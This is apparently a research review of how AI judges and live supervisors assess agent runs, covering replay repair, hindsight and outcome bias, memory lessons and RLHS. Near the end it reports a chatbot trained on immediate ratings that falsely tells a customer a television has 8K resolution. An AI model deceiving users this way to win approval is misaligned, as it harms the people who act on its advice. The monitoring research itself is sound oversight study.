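In the following experiments, AI models judge other AI models working as agents. Researchers use AI judges partly because a person who has seen how a run ended can't forget it, while a model remembers nothing between sessions unless someone supplies the earlier material. A researcher can show a model a run up to step 7 and ask for a verdict, then show a fresh copy the whole run and ask again. In a simulation, the researcher can also rerun the agent from just before step 7. Nobody could do this with the surgeons, the jurors or the people supervising agents at checkpoints. The results may not apply to human reviewers, though, because models may not share their biases and don't get tired.

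### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can find the decisive mistake in a failed run and fix it with a single action. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they read documents, pay refunds, cancel orders, send e-mails and adjust the stock. The tasks contain traps. For example, when a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, the agent has to notice that one policy is out of date and that a memo with a dull title changes the promised dates. At the end, a program compares the refunds (to the cent), cancellations, stock and e-mails with the correct ones, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

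Suppose a model says that the agent went wrong at step 43 and proposes a different action. Software restores the office to its state just before step 43 by repeating every earlier action and checking that every response is identical. It then carries out the proposed action, and the same agent continues alone to the end. Because the agent may behave differently each time, Canale and Soulis ran five continuations. They ran five more from the same point with the agent's original action, as a placebo, to find out how often it would have recovered anyway. The difference is the score, which they call causal repair:

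causal repair = (successes with the new action) / 5 − (successes with the original action) / 5.

In one late-delivery run, the agent failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a new e-mail at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five with its original e-mail, so each of these models scored +80 percentage points. Two models went back to step 34 and had the agent open an order, which raised its successes from none to three, a score of +60. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because the agent succeeded three times when it repeated its own refund and never after the change.

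Without the placebo, researchers could credit a diagnosis for a recovery that happened by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. *MASIF* (2026) used a similar control on teams of agents. It found that replaying a step unchanged rescued 42.1% of failed runs in one set of maths tasks, and that correcting the step brought no clear extra benefit. Recovery without a correction can also be rare. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that restarting the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9% of 536 failures, while one targeted correction repaired about 20%. These rates differ so much that researchers have to measure the placebo's success rate in each setting.

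Most tests of diagnosis compare the model's answer with a label, the step that an annotator considered decisive. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best of the 11 judges scored on finished runs named the labelled step only about 45% of the time. Some of those misses may not be errors. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can fix the run, but only one matches the label. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators labelled each failure independently, and all three chose the same point in only 74% of cases.

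A crude rule can also score well against labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of runs, always naming the last step matched the label 96% of the time. The rule does much worse under replay, where GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when Canale and Soulis made it choose the last one.

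Replay therefore seems to be the better test of whether a correction works. It is less suited to finding where a failure began, because a late repair scores as well as an early one.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis used replay to compare two kinds of review. In the first, which they call an autopsy, the model reads the whole run and is told that the run failed, but not why. It then names one step and one replacement action.

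In live oversight, the model reviews the run as it happens, without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an e-mail, a stock adjustment or declaring the task finished), it sees the run so far and the pending action, and either lets the agent proceed or substitutes another action. It may intervene only once. The average run had 17 of these checkpoints.

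Both tests used the same 62 failures. Canale and Soulis had kept only runs in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered after a restart. Four models took both tests:

| Model | Autopsy | Live | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | 0.002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | 0.765 |
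| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | 0.609 |

Only Sol did significantly worse live. The 95% confidence interval for its gap is −23 to −5, and the gap remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. The other three gaps may be zero, but with 62 runs the intervals are wide. Luna's interval, −14 to +6, overlaps with Sol's, so it isn't clear that Sol differs from the others.

An office that chose its live supervisor by how well each model explained past failures could easily pick Sol over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with freely available weights. But DeepSeek scored +43.5 live on the same failures, and its overall live score was significantly better than Sol's.

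The tests differed in more than timing, because the live supervisor could act only at checkpoints, while the model doing the autopsy could pick any step. Canale and Soulis think this doesn't explain Sol's gap, because Sol named a checkpoint in 90% of its valid autopsies anyway, and those scored +48.2. They acknowledge that the direct test, an autopsy restricted to checkpoints, is still missing.

Knowing that the run failed is probably a bigger advantage, because a model doing an autopsy only has to find where the mistake is, not decide whether there is one. But if the run didn't fail, being told that it did could lead a judge to find fault with sound work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect an agent's files and run its code, and found that a casual remark that the agent might not have finished flipped about one in ten of their correct verdicts. The autopsies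 included no successful runs, so they can't show how often a model would invent a mistake if wrongly told that the run had failed.

### False alarms

The live test included 25 successful runs. Luna intervened in eight, Sol and DeepSeek in three each, Gemini in two and Haiku in one. These false alarms did almost no harm. In most, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or e-mail with its own, and the agent still completed the task. The scoring deducted five points for each intervention to account for the disruption.

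All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they seem to have been good at detecting problems. But they may have been recognising the agent instead. Most of the successful runs came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger model that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could have scored well by never intervening when a run looked like Qwen's. Canale and Soulis checked this by adding six successful runs from the weaker agents. If the supervisors had relied on style, they would have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes than on Qwen's, but the false alarm rate was 8% for the weaker agents and 18% for Qwen.

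False alarms would matter more in an office where most runs go well. Suppose that 5% of runs are heading for failure and that Sol intervenes in all of those and, as in the test, in 12% of the rest. In 1,000 runs it would interrupt 50 that needed help and 114 that didn't, so about 70% of its interventions would be unnecessary. (Three false alarms in 25 runs is a rough basis for the 12%.)

### Why Sol acted too early

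Sol intervened in every failing run, so it lost points by choosing the wrong moment or the wrong action. Canale and Soulis found that in 81% of its interventions, Sol made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Sol also intervened earliest, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it named in its own autopsy.

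Canale and Soulis suggest that an early read leaves the later decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake again. If a supervisor replaced the invoice agent's deletion at step 7 with another look at the suppliers' records, the agent might read them, fail to see why they matter and delete the invoices anyway. Replacing the deletion with a backup would protect the records whatever the agent did next.

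Allowing only one intervention per run probably made this worse. A supervisor that had already intervened couldn't step in again if the agent repeated its mistake, as it could in a real office. Sol also wrote the least at each checkpoint, about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and answer, compared with roughly 5,900 for Gemini and 8,700 for DeepSeek. Writing so little might have contributed, although Haiku wrote only about 1,700 tokens and did no worse live than in its autopsies.

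Other studies suggest that timing is hard to get right. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) found that small models repeatedly delayed intervening and that the best models only roughly matched the moments people chose. It recommends collecting many people's opinions about when to intervene, because there may be no single right moment.

Training can help AI judges supervise runs in progress. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a supervisor for programming agents that learned from finished runs and then supervised live ones. It raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 22 out of 50. The researchers rated 45% of its interventions as beneficial without looking at what happened next, because a lucky continuation can make bad advice look good.

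Some failures may not be visible partway through a run. Zhao and colleagues tested simple detectors on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each run. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. In customer-service tasks, no detector reached 0.70 even with the full record. In programming tasks, a detector that looked only at the size of the run scored about 0.79 after the first quarter, because failed runs tended to be shorter. But a live supervisor doesn't know how long a run will be, so they can't tell when a quarter of it has passed.

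### Seeing what an action led to

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the reviewer's task the same and changed only how much of the run the reviewer saw. The reviewers were decision models, which answer with a choice or a score instead of text, and ordinary language models set up to answer in the same form. Most of the detailed results are for a decision model called JEV. The agents did household chores by typing commands in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

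In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV scored from 0 to 1 whether each action had made a useful contribution:

| Action | Run up to the action | Plus its immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
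| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When JEV saw only the run so far, it rated the premature move highly and the trip to the microwave poorly. Seeing the immediate result made these ratings worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet, as the task seemed to require. Once JEV could see the mug being heated, it rated opening the microwave much higher. The score for the second look around, which added nothing at any point, hardly changed.

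Hindsight helped the judge here, because the point of opening a microwave is what it allows the agent to do next. But even after seeing the whole run, the judge scored putting the cold mug away, which the agent had to undo, higher than going to the microwave.

Liu and colleagues ranked the actions in each of 167 runs by score and measured how far the ranking moved as they revealed more. Adding the immediate result moved an action an average of 1.95 places from its original rank, and showing the whole run moved it 3.30 places. This is a considerable change for runs that averaged about 17 actions.

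A changed ranking isn't necessarily better. Liu and colleagues also looked at moments when the agent could finish an easy part of the task but needed to do something else first, such as heating the mug. In runs that eventually succeeded, JEV's average score for the next action rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the rest of the run, and scores rose for all six models. But because all of these runs succeeded, some of the increase could be a reaction to the good ending. JEV's score for the agent's second look around stayed steady, which suggests that JEV wasn't just raising every score, but this is only one action.

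### Two questions about the same action

Liu and colleagues also varied what they asked. The success question was how likely the agent was to complete the task if it took this action and then continued as usual. The contribution question was whether the action had helped towards the goal. They compared the two on 462 runs, with the whole run visible and any explicit success label hidden. These are JEV's average scores:

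| Type of action | Success question | Contribution question |
|---|---|---|
| Completed part of the task | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changed nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a single run, actions that completed part of the task scored only 0.05 higher than useless ones on the success question, but 0.36 higher on the contribution question. All six models distinguished the two kinds of action better when asked the contribution question.

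The success question asks for a probability, so its answer can differ between actions in the same run. An agent that eventually failed may still have had a good chance of succeeding when it was at step 3. Liu and colleagues say that once the judge can see how the run ended, the answer is the same for every action. But a judge that bases its answer on the ending shows the same hindsight bias as Fischhoff's students.

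But even a judge without hindsight bias would have trouble using the success question to pick out useful actions, because the answer measures how good the agent's position is rather than how much the action changed it. If an agent with a 90% chance of success wastes a step looking around, its chance is still 90%, so the useless step scores 0.9. If another agent raises its chance from 30% to 60% by finding the right object, that excellent step scores only 0.6.

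The wording of the contribution question may also have helped by warning the AI judge against outcome bias. It included the statement that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress" and added that later success does not justify an unnecessary detour. The warning is a bit like the judge's instruction in the flood trial, which showed no sign of working on jurors. Liu and colleagues did not test the question without the warning, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from it.

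In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found a similar effect of wording at a simulated customer-support desk. He made matching pairs of runs, one correct and one with a single fault, such as a refund paid without the required eligibility check. He scored the judge by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply scored 0.69. The same model scored 1.00 when he told it to check each step.

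However, the step-checking judge scored only 0.18 on runs where the agent's fault was making up a promise in its reply to the customer. The judge could see the reply but mostly failed to check it. An AI judge is therefore likely to neglect whatever its question leaves out. For the invoice run, "Did each step follow the rules?" and "Is the closing summary true?" would need to be separate questions.

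What a supervisor is trained to predict also matters during a run. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) trained the same kind of supervisor on the same data to predict either whether the agent would fail or how much an intervention would help. Compared with the best available choice, the supervisor that predicted failure had an average loss of 0.513, and the one that predicted the benefit of intervening had an average loss of 0.094. This makes sense because a supervisor can't help a run that is beyond saving, even if it predicts the failure accurately.

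### Training an agent on the verdicts

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model as an agent. In the standard method, GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, depending on how the attempt's result compares with the group's. To tell the actions apart, Liu and colleagues added a term for each one:

credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × (JEV's score − the group's average score).

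Using the gaps above, a useful action would get only about 0.025 more credit than a useless one in the same run with the success question, but about 0.18 more with the contribution question. They trained the agent with each combination of question and view, both in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. These are the shares of test tasks that the trained agents completed:

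| Verdicts used in training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (final result only) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Success question, run up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Contribution question, run up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Success question, whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Contribution question, whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The effect of hindsight depended on which question JEV was asked. In ALFWorld, showing JEV the whole run raised the agent's success by 4.6 points with the contribution question and lowered it by 9.7 points with the success question. The choice of question made almost no difference when JEV saw only the run up to the action, but a 13.6-point difference when it saw everything. In WebShop the pattern was weaker, and hindsight didn't hurt with either question.

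A likely reason for the poor ALFWorld result is that a judge that has seen the ending mostly repeats the final result when it answers the success question. The agent learns little more about which actions helped, and good steps in failed attempts lose credit twice. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) found a similar problem with live monitors. Monitors that learned to treat every step of a failed run as a sign of failure wrongly stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs. This fell to about 28% when the training data marked the step at which each run went wrong.

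JEV was a poor agent itself, completing only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks and 14.7% of those in which one part had to come before another, such as heating a mug before putting it away. The agent it trained when it was asked the contribution question and shown the whole run completed 86.8% of those ordered tasks. So a judge doesn't have to be able to do the job, at least if it can see the result first. That is encouraging for people who review agents more capable than themselves, although the chores were simple and no run lasted more than 30 actions.

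The exact sizes of these gains are less certain than they look in the table. The figures for training on the final result alone come from an earlier paper, so other differences in the set-up could account for part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also tested each trained agent three times but don't appear to have repeated the training, which can give different results each time. The gap between 69.3% and 82.9% is still large enough to take seriously, but the one between 79.0% and 82.9% could be chance.

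Another experiment found no consistent advantage for hindsight. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, had a model comment on an agent's actions in programming and data tasks, then gave the comments to the agent for a second attempt. The model either saw the run up to each action or read the whole run at once, and in neither case did it learn the official result. Four agents took part:

| Agent | First attempt | Comments from the run up to each action | Comments from the whole run |
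|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Misplaced credit may do more damage in training than in comments, because training applies every score automatically, while an agent reading comments can judge which to follow. The methods also differed in effort, since the model commented on one action at a time in one version and on the whole run at once in the other.

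### Precautions that look useless afterwards

Hindsight can also undervalue actions that were sensible but turned out to be unnecessary. *TrajEvolve* (2026) labels an action redundant if a successful run still succeeds when replayed without it. In one example, an agent had to put a clean knife on a side table and began by opening two drawers unrelated to the task. The run succeeds without those steps, so the method labels them redundant, even though an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has to search for it.

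A backup has the same problem. If the invoice agent makes one and the ledger turns out to contain only real duplicates, deleting the backup from the run changes nothing. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) asks how necessary each action was, given that the run succeeded, and the honest answer for this backup is that it wasn't necessary at all. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to skip backups. The contribution question might have the same effect, but Liu and colleagues tested household chores and shopping, where precautions hardly matter. (A different approach, MONA, avoids the problem by having the overseer approve actions without seeing their outcomes.)

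Replay doesn't automatically solve this either. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge compares successful and failed runs and picks out the actions that may have made the difference. The method then restores the simulation to the moments just before and just after each of those actions, lets the agent continue several times from both points, and gives the action extra credit only if the agent's success rate went up. This guards against a judge with a plausible but wrong theory. Compared with training on the final result alone, it improved average results by about 10% for one small agent and 7% for another. But every continuation starts in the same world, and if that world has no genuine look-alike invoices, the success rate is the same before and after the backup.

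To credit the backup properly, engineers would have to replay step 7 on many ledgers that look identical to the agent at that point but differ in whether the marked invoices are genuine. Suppose that 5 ledgers in 100 contain a genuine one, and that a run succeeds if the office doesn't permanently lose any genuine record. Replacing the bare deletion with a backup would then score 0 on 95 ledgers and +100 on the other 5, for an average of +5 points. That is ample benefit for a step that takes almost no effort.

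## Chance outcomes in the verdicts of language models

A run can fail even if the agent made no mistake. Canale and Soulis largely kept bad luck out of their replay tests by using only tasks at which the agent usually failed, so those tests can't show how an AI model treats a sound decision that fails by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied this in models acting as agents that learn from their own runs. After each run, such an agent writes a short lesson into its memory and reads it before the next run. The lesson is a kind of verdict, because it is advice on whether to do the same thing again.

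### A good choice that failed

Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. An agent could do each task with either of two tools that cost the same. A log recorded how often each tool had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. In every task, the better tool would still have had the higher success rate after any one further result.

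In the previous run, a scripted agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the result, so it was not evidence of whether the choice had been wise. A model then wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. The analysis plan was public before the study began, and the study collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

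Models that read a lesson from the better tool's chance failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. With the success rates in the sample task, choosing the worse tool in 11.6% of runs would lower the agent's overall success rate by just under 3 percentage points.

After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that advised trying the other tool immediately if the first one fails during a run. The advice was sensible, but in the next session the model applied it to the start of a new run. It chose the worse tool because the better one had "just failed", although failures were independent according to the log. When given the irrelevant note instead, the same model stayed with the better tool and pointed out that the earlier failure didn't matter.

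### Separating the lesson from the failure

A model might abandon a tool simply because it has just failed, whatever is in its memory. Lessons might also make models choose badly in general, even after a success. To separate these effects from the one of interest, Nakayashiki compared how often models chose the worse tool in four situations:

| What the model read | Better tool had succeeded | Better tool had failed |
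|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The interaction is the difference between the two rows' differences:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. If models had reacted only to the failure, the values in both rows would have risen by the same amount and the interaction would be zero.

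The lesson had this effect only when paired with news of a failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Perhaps advice to switch seems relevant only after a failure, or perhaps the lesson works by repeating the bad news. A note that recorded the failure without giving advice would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

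Most of the effect came from tasks in which switching was not clearly a mistake. In half of the tasks, the log stated that failures were independent one-off events, and there the interaction was 4.2 points. In the other half it was 18.1 points. Without that statement, a failure could mean that the tool is still broken. If q is the probability that it is broken and certain to fail again, then with the sample task's success rates switching makes sense when

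(1 − q) × 0.842 < 0.604,

which means that q must be above about 28%. That is a lot to infer from one temporary error, especially as the models also read that both tools were working that day. Models with the irrelevant note knew about the same failure and almost never switched. The lesson changed the choice without adding any new facts about the tools.

### A bad choice that succeeded

In the opposite case, the scripted agent used the worse tool and it happened to work. Afterwards, models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The interaction was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to learning to prefer the worse tool, choosing it in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the note.

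This is surprising, because people rated a mission manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a real success. The difference may be partly because the log contained hundreds of results showing that the other tool was better. An accounts office has no such log for skipped backups. If the invoice agent deletes records without a backup and the books balance, its memory contains no evidence against doing so again, so the near-zero result offers little reassurance about that case.

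The instructions for writing lessons may also have contributed. They came from ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents that uses different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. The scripts also differed, in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. Nakayashiki didn't test either explanation separately.

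### Two changes to the instruction

The study tried two remedies. One added a note about decision quality, which told the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time and that one outcome is "not by itself evidence that the decision was right or wrong". The other replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change.

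The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance:

| Model | Standard lesson | With decision-quality note | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
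| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The decision-quality note removed only about a third of the effect. The warning in Liu and colleagues' contribution question is similar, so it may have helped less than it seems. The single instruction did better on average, but it changed two things at once, and nobody knows which change mattered.

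The average interaction was still 7.2 points with the note and 2.7 with the single instruction. Of the six models with the largest effects, the note clearly helped three and the single instruction clearly helped five, but neither remedy clearly helped Mistral.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that every failure in the study was uninformative. A model allowed to answer "change nothing" might also give that answer when a tool really has broken. Until someone tests the remedies on informative failures too, it's hard to tell whether they make models better at judging outcomes or just less responsive to them.

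The models differ greatly in how often they choose the worse tool, but these differences are hard to spot by reading their lessons. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from a chance failure and never chose it afterwards. In one of these lessons, it explained that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok never named the worse tool in its lessons from a chance failure but still chose it 10.5% of the time. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model could have chosen the worse tool rarely because it wrote good lessons or because it read them carefully.

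A model that generally resists bad advice can still be swayed by its own lessons. Nakayashiki also planted a note that ordered the model to use the worse tool, without giving a reason. Kimi ignored this order in all 1,024 answers, but its own lessons changed its choice in about one task in eight.

### Reconstructing a forecast after the outcome

Switching tools after a failure is closest to outcome bias. Researchers have also tested models for hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found evidence of each bias in at least some models. According to Nakayashiki, a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. The models in both studies are now well out of date.

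*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a newer test, which used 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In one session, a model forecast how likely an outcome was. In separate sessions, the same model was told that the outcome had happened, then reconstructed what it would have predicted. For half of these reconstructions, it was also told to set the outcome aside. The test used each of the two outcomes in turn as the one that had happened, so the average shift doesn't depend on which was really more likely.

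These are the average differences between reconstruction and forecast, in percentage points. (The right-hand column adds two of the published averages.)

| Model | Instructed to set the outcome aside | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
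| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | −4.0 | −3.1 |

Without the instruction, three models shifted by more than four times the 10.8-point average of Fischhoff's students. A shift this large is probably not just hindsight bias, and the models may have been answering whether the outcome had happened. When Jhang told Sol the outcome and just repeated the forecast question, Sol answered 100% every time. Still, a reviewer who asks a model how predictable a supplier's complaint was could easily get this kind of answer without noticing.

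With the instruction, the models did better than people usually do. Fischhoff's students still shifted by 9.2 points under a similar instruction, while most of these models ended up slightly below their own forecasts, which may mean they overcorrected a little.

The instruction works less well with some answer formats. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b's reconstructions were 6.2 points above its forecasts even with the instruction. The situations also came from a public collection that the models could have seen in training, and each was much shorter than an agent's log.

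Sol's results show why one test is not enough to choose a reviewer. Sol never chose the worse tool in the four situations used to measure the effect of bad luck, but without the right instruction its reconstructed forecasts were off by 46 points. These results don't conflict, because the tasks are quite different, but an office that had seen only the first result might wrongly conclude that outcomes don't affect Sol.

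### Evidence that arrives after the decision

An instruction to set the outcome aside is easiest to follow when the outcome is one sentence. In a medical record, later knowledge affects what the doctor writes about the patient's first hours in hospital. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes a diagnosis. They gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

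| Description | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed from records of the patient's arrival and earlier health | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style used to test medical AI agents | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge notes, written after the diagnosis | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the descriptions left the gaps about the same. The histories often listed procedures that doctors had already performed and contained revealing words such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. A summary of the invoice run could reveal the outcome in the same way. If someone writes it after the complaint and mentions that one supplier delivers twice a day, deleting the word "complaint" won't do much to hide what happened.

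The gap overstates the effect of hindsight, because some patients would have described the telling symptoms when they arrived, but the database has no doctor's notes from that moment. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on that effect.

Seeing the whole record also makes the important evidence look easier to find than it was. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 cases in two ways. In one, it requested evidence step by step, as a doctor would. In the other, it first read the complete case, without the official diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the evidence. After three rounds, 33.1% of diagnoses were correct when the evidence was gathered step by step, compared with 73.5% when it was picked from the complete case.

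Part of the gap arose because some requests produced nothing new. But when Ling gave both methods the same number of facts, the figure for evidence picked afterwards was still 63.0%. In 64.6% of cases, the model working step by step did not reach the fact it ranked first in hindsight within six requests.

A model that reviews a finished run can see at once which page of the ledger mattered. It may conclude that the agent should obviously have looked there, even though the model might well have missed that page in the agent's position. Liu and colleagues found that seeing the whole run helps a judge recognise useful steps, but that is different from deciding whether the agent should have known to take them.

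Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tried to get the benefit of hindsight without hindsight bias. Medical AI systems made decisions at successive points in a hospital stay, using only the evidence available so far. An AI judge that knew the final diagnosis then rated each decision. The judge did not see later evidence, and it was instructed to accept any defensible choice and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis the evidence didn't yet support.

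In the group of 96 heart patients, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Chen and colleagues adjusted this figure using clinicians' ratings of a sample, so it doesn't depend only on the AI judge. The judge and the clinicians disagreed most about potential harm, arguably the most important rating. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the rules prevented hindsight bias, because the clinicians also knew the final diagnosis.

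### When a model screens runs for a human reviewer

An office might have a model read the logs first and pass on only the suspicious runs. If chance outcomes affect which runs the model passes on, the human reviewer will see a skewed sample.

In the earlier example of sound and unsound decisions, 25 out of 100 failed. A model that flags every failure and nothing else sends the reviewer those 25 cases. She finds that 20 of them, or 80%, were unsound, and reasonably concludes that the model identifies unsound decisions well. She never sees the 30 unsound decisions that happened to succeed.

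An automatic check of the final result has the same weakness. Mohammadi cites earlier research in which checks of a database's final state gave credit to runs that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing. Such a check would pass the invoice agent, despite the missing backup, in any month when the books balanced.

The model's explanation can also influence the reviewer. The lessons about tools changed decisions even though every reader could have checked the advice against the complete log. Those readers were models, and people might be more or less sceptical. But people who missed errors in Magentic-UI's work were more confident when green ticks marked the requirements as met, so it would be risky to assume that people ignore a screener's opinion.

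Adding a second model may not help if it reads the first one's verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, two AI judges inspected the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false note from an earlier screening by a supposed expert. It deferred to the note and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge scored the run 0.99.

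An office could test a screener before relying on it. Nakayashiki recommends using chance outcomes to test instructions for writing lessons, and the same approach would work for verdicts. The office could show the screener the same invoice log twice, once ending with a supplier's complaint and once with balanced books. If the log already contains everything relevant to the decision, the screener should give step 7 the same verdict both times. The test should also include some failures that do reveal a fault, since a screener could pass the first part by ignoring outcomes.

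The reviewer should also read a few runs that the model did not flag. In the example, 30 of the 75 unflagged decisions were unsound, so if she picked five at random from a large set of such runs, the chance of finding at least one unsound decision would be

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%.

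## Collecting feedback after simulated consequences: the RLHS method

A rater who gives her verdict before anything has happened can't be swayed by a bad outcome, but she has to predict the outcome, and the AI she is rating can influence her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such verdicts teaches an AI to raise people's expectations, whether or not the AI helps them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, software simulates what happens when someone follows the AI's advice, and the rater gives a verdict only after seeing the result. They compare it with the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using ratings collected as soon as the conversation ends for the latter.

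### How bad advice can earn a good rating

Most of the experiments concern a shop's chatbot. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted to pay as little as possible. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that option B had 8K, although its product information didn't specify B's resolution, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight recommended option C.

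Liang and colleagues score the customer's true utility as −1 if she buys an item without the feature she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If the item has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid. Assuming that B does not have 8K, these are the scores:

| Customer's choice | Price | 8K | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
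| Option B | $1,010 | No | −1 |
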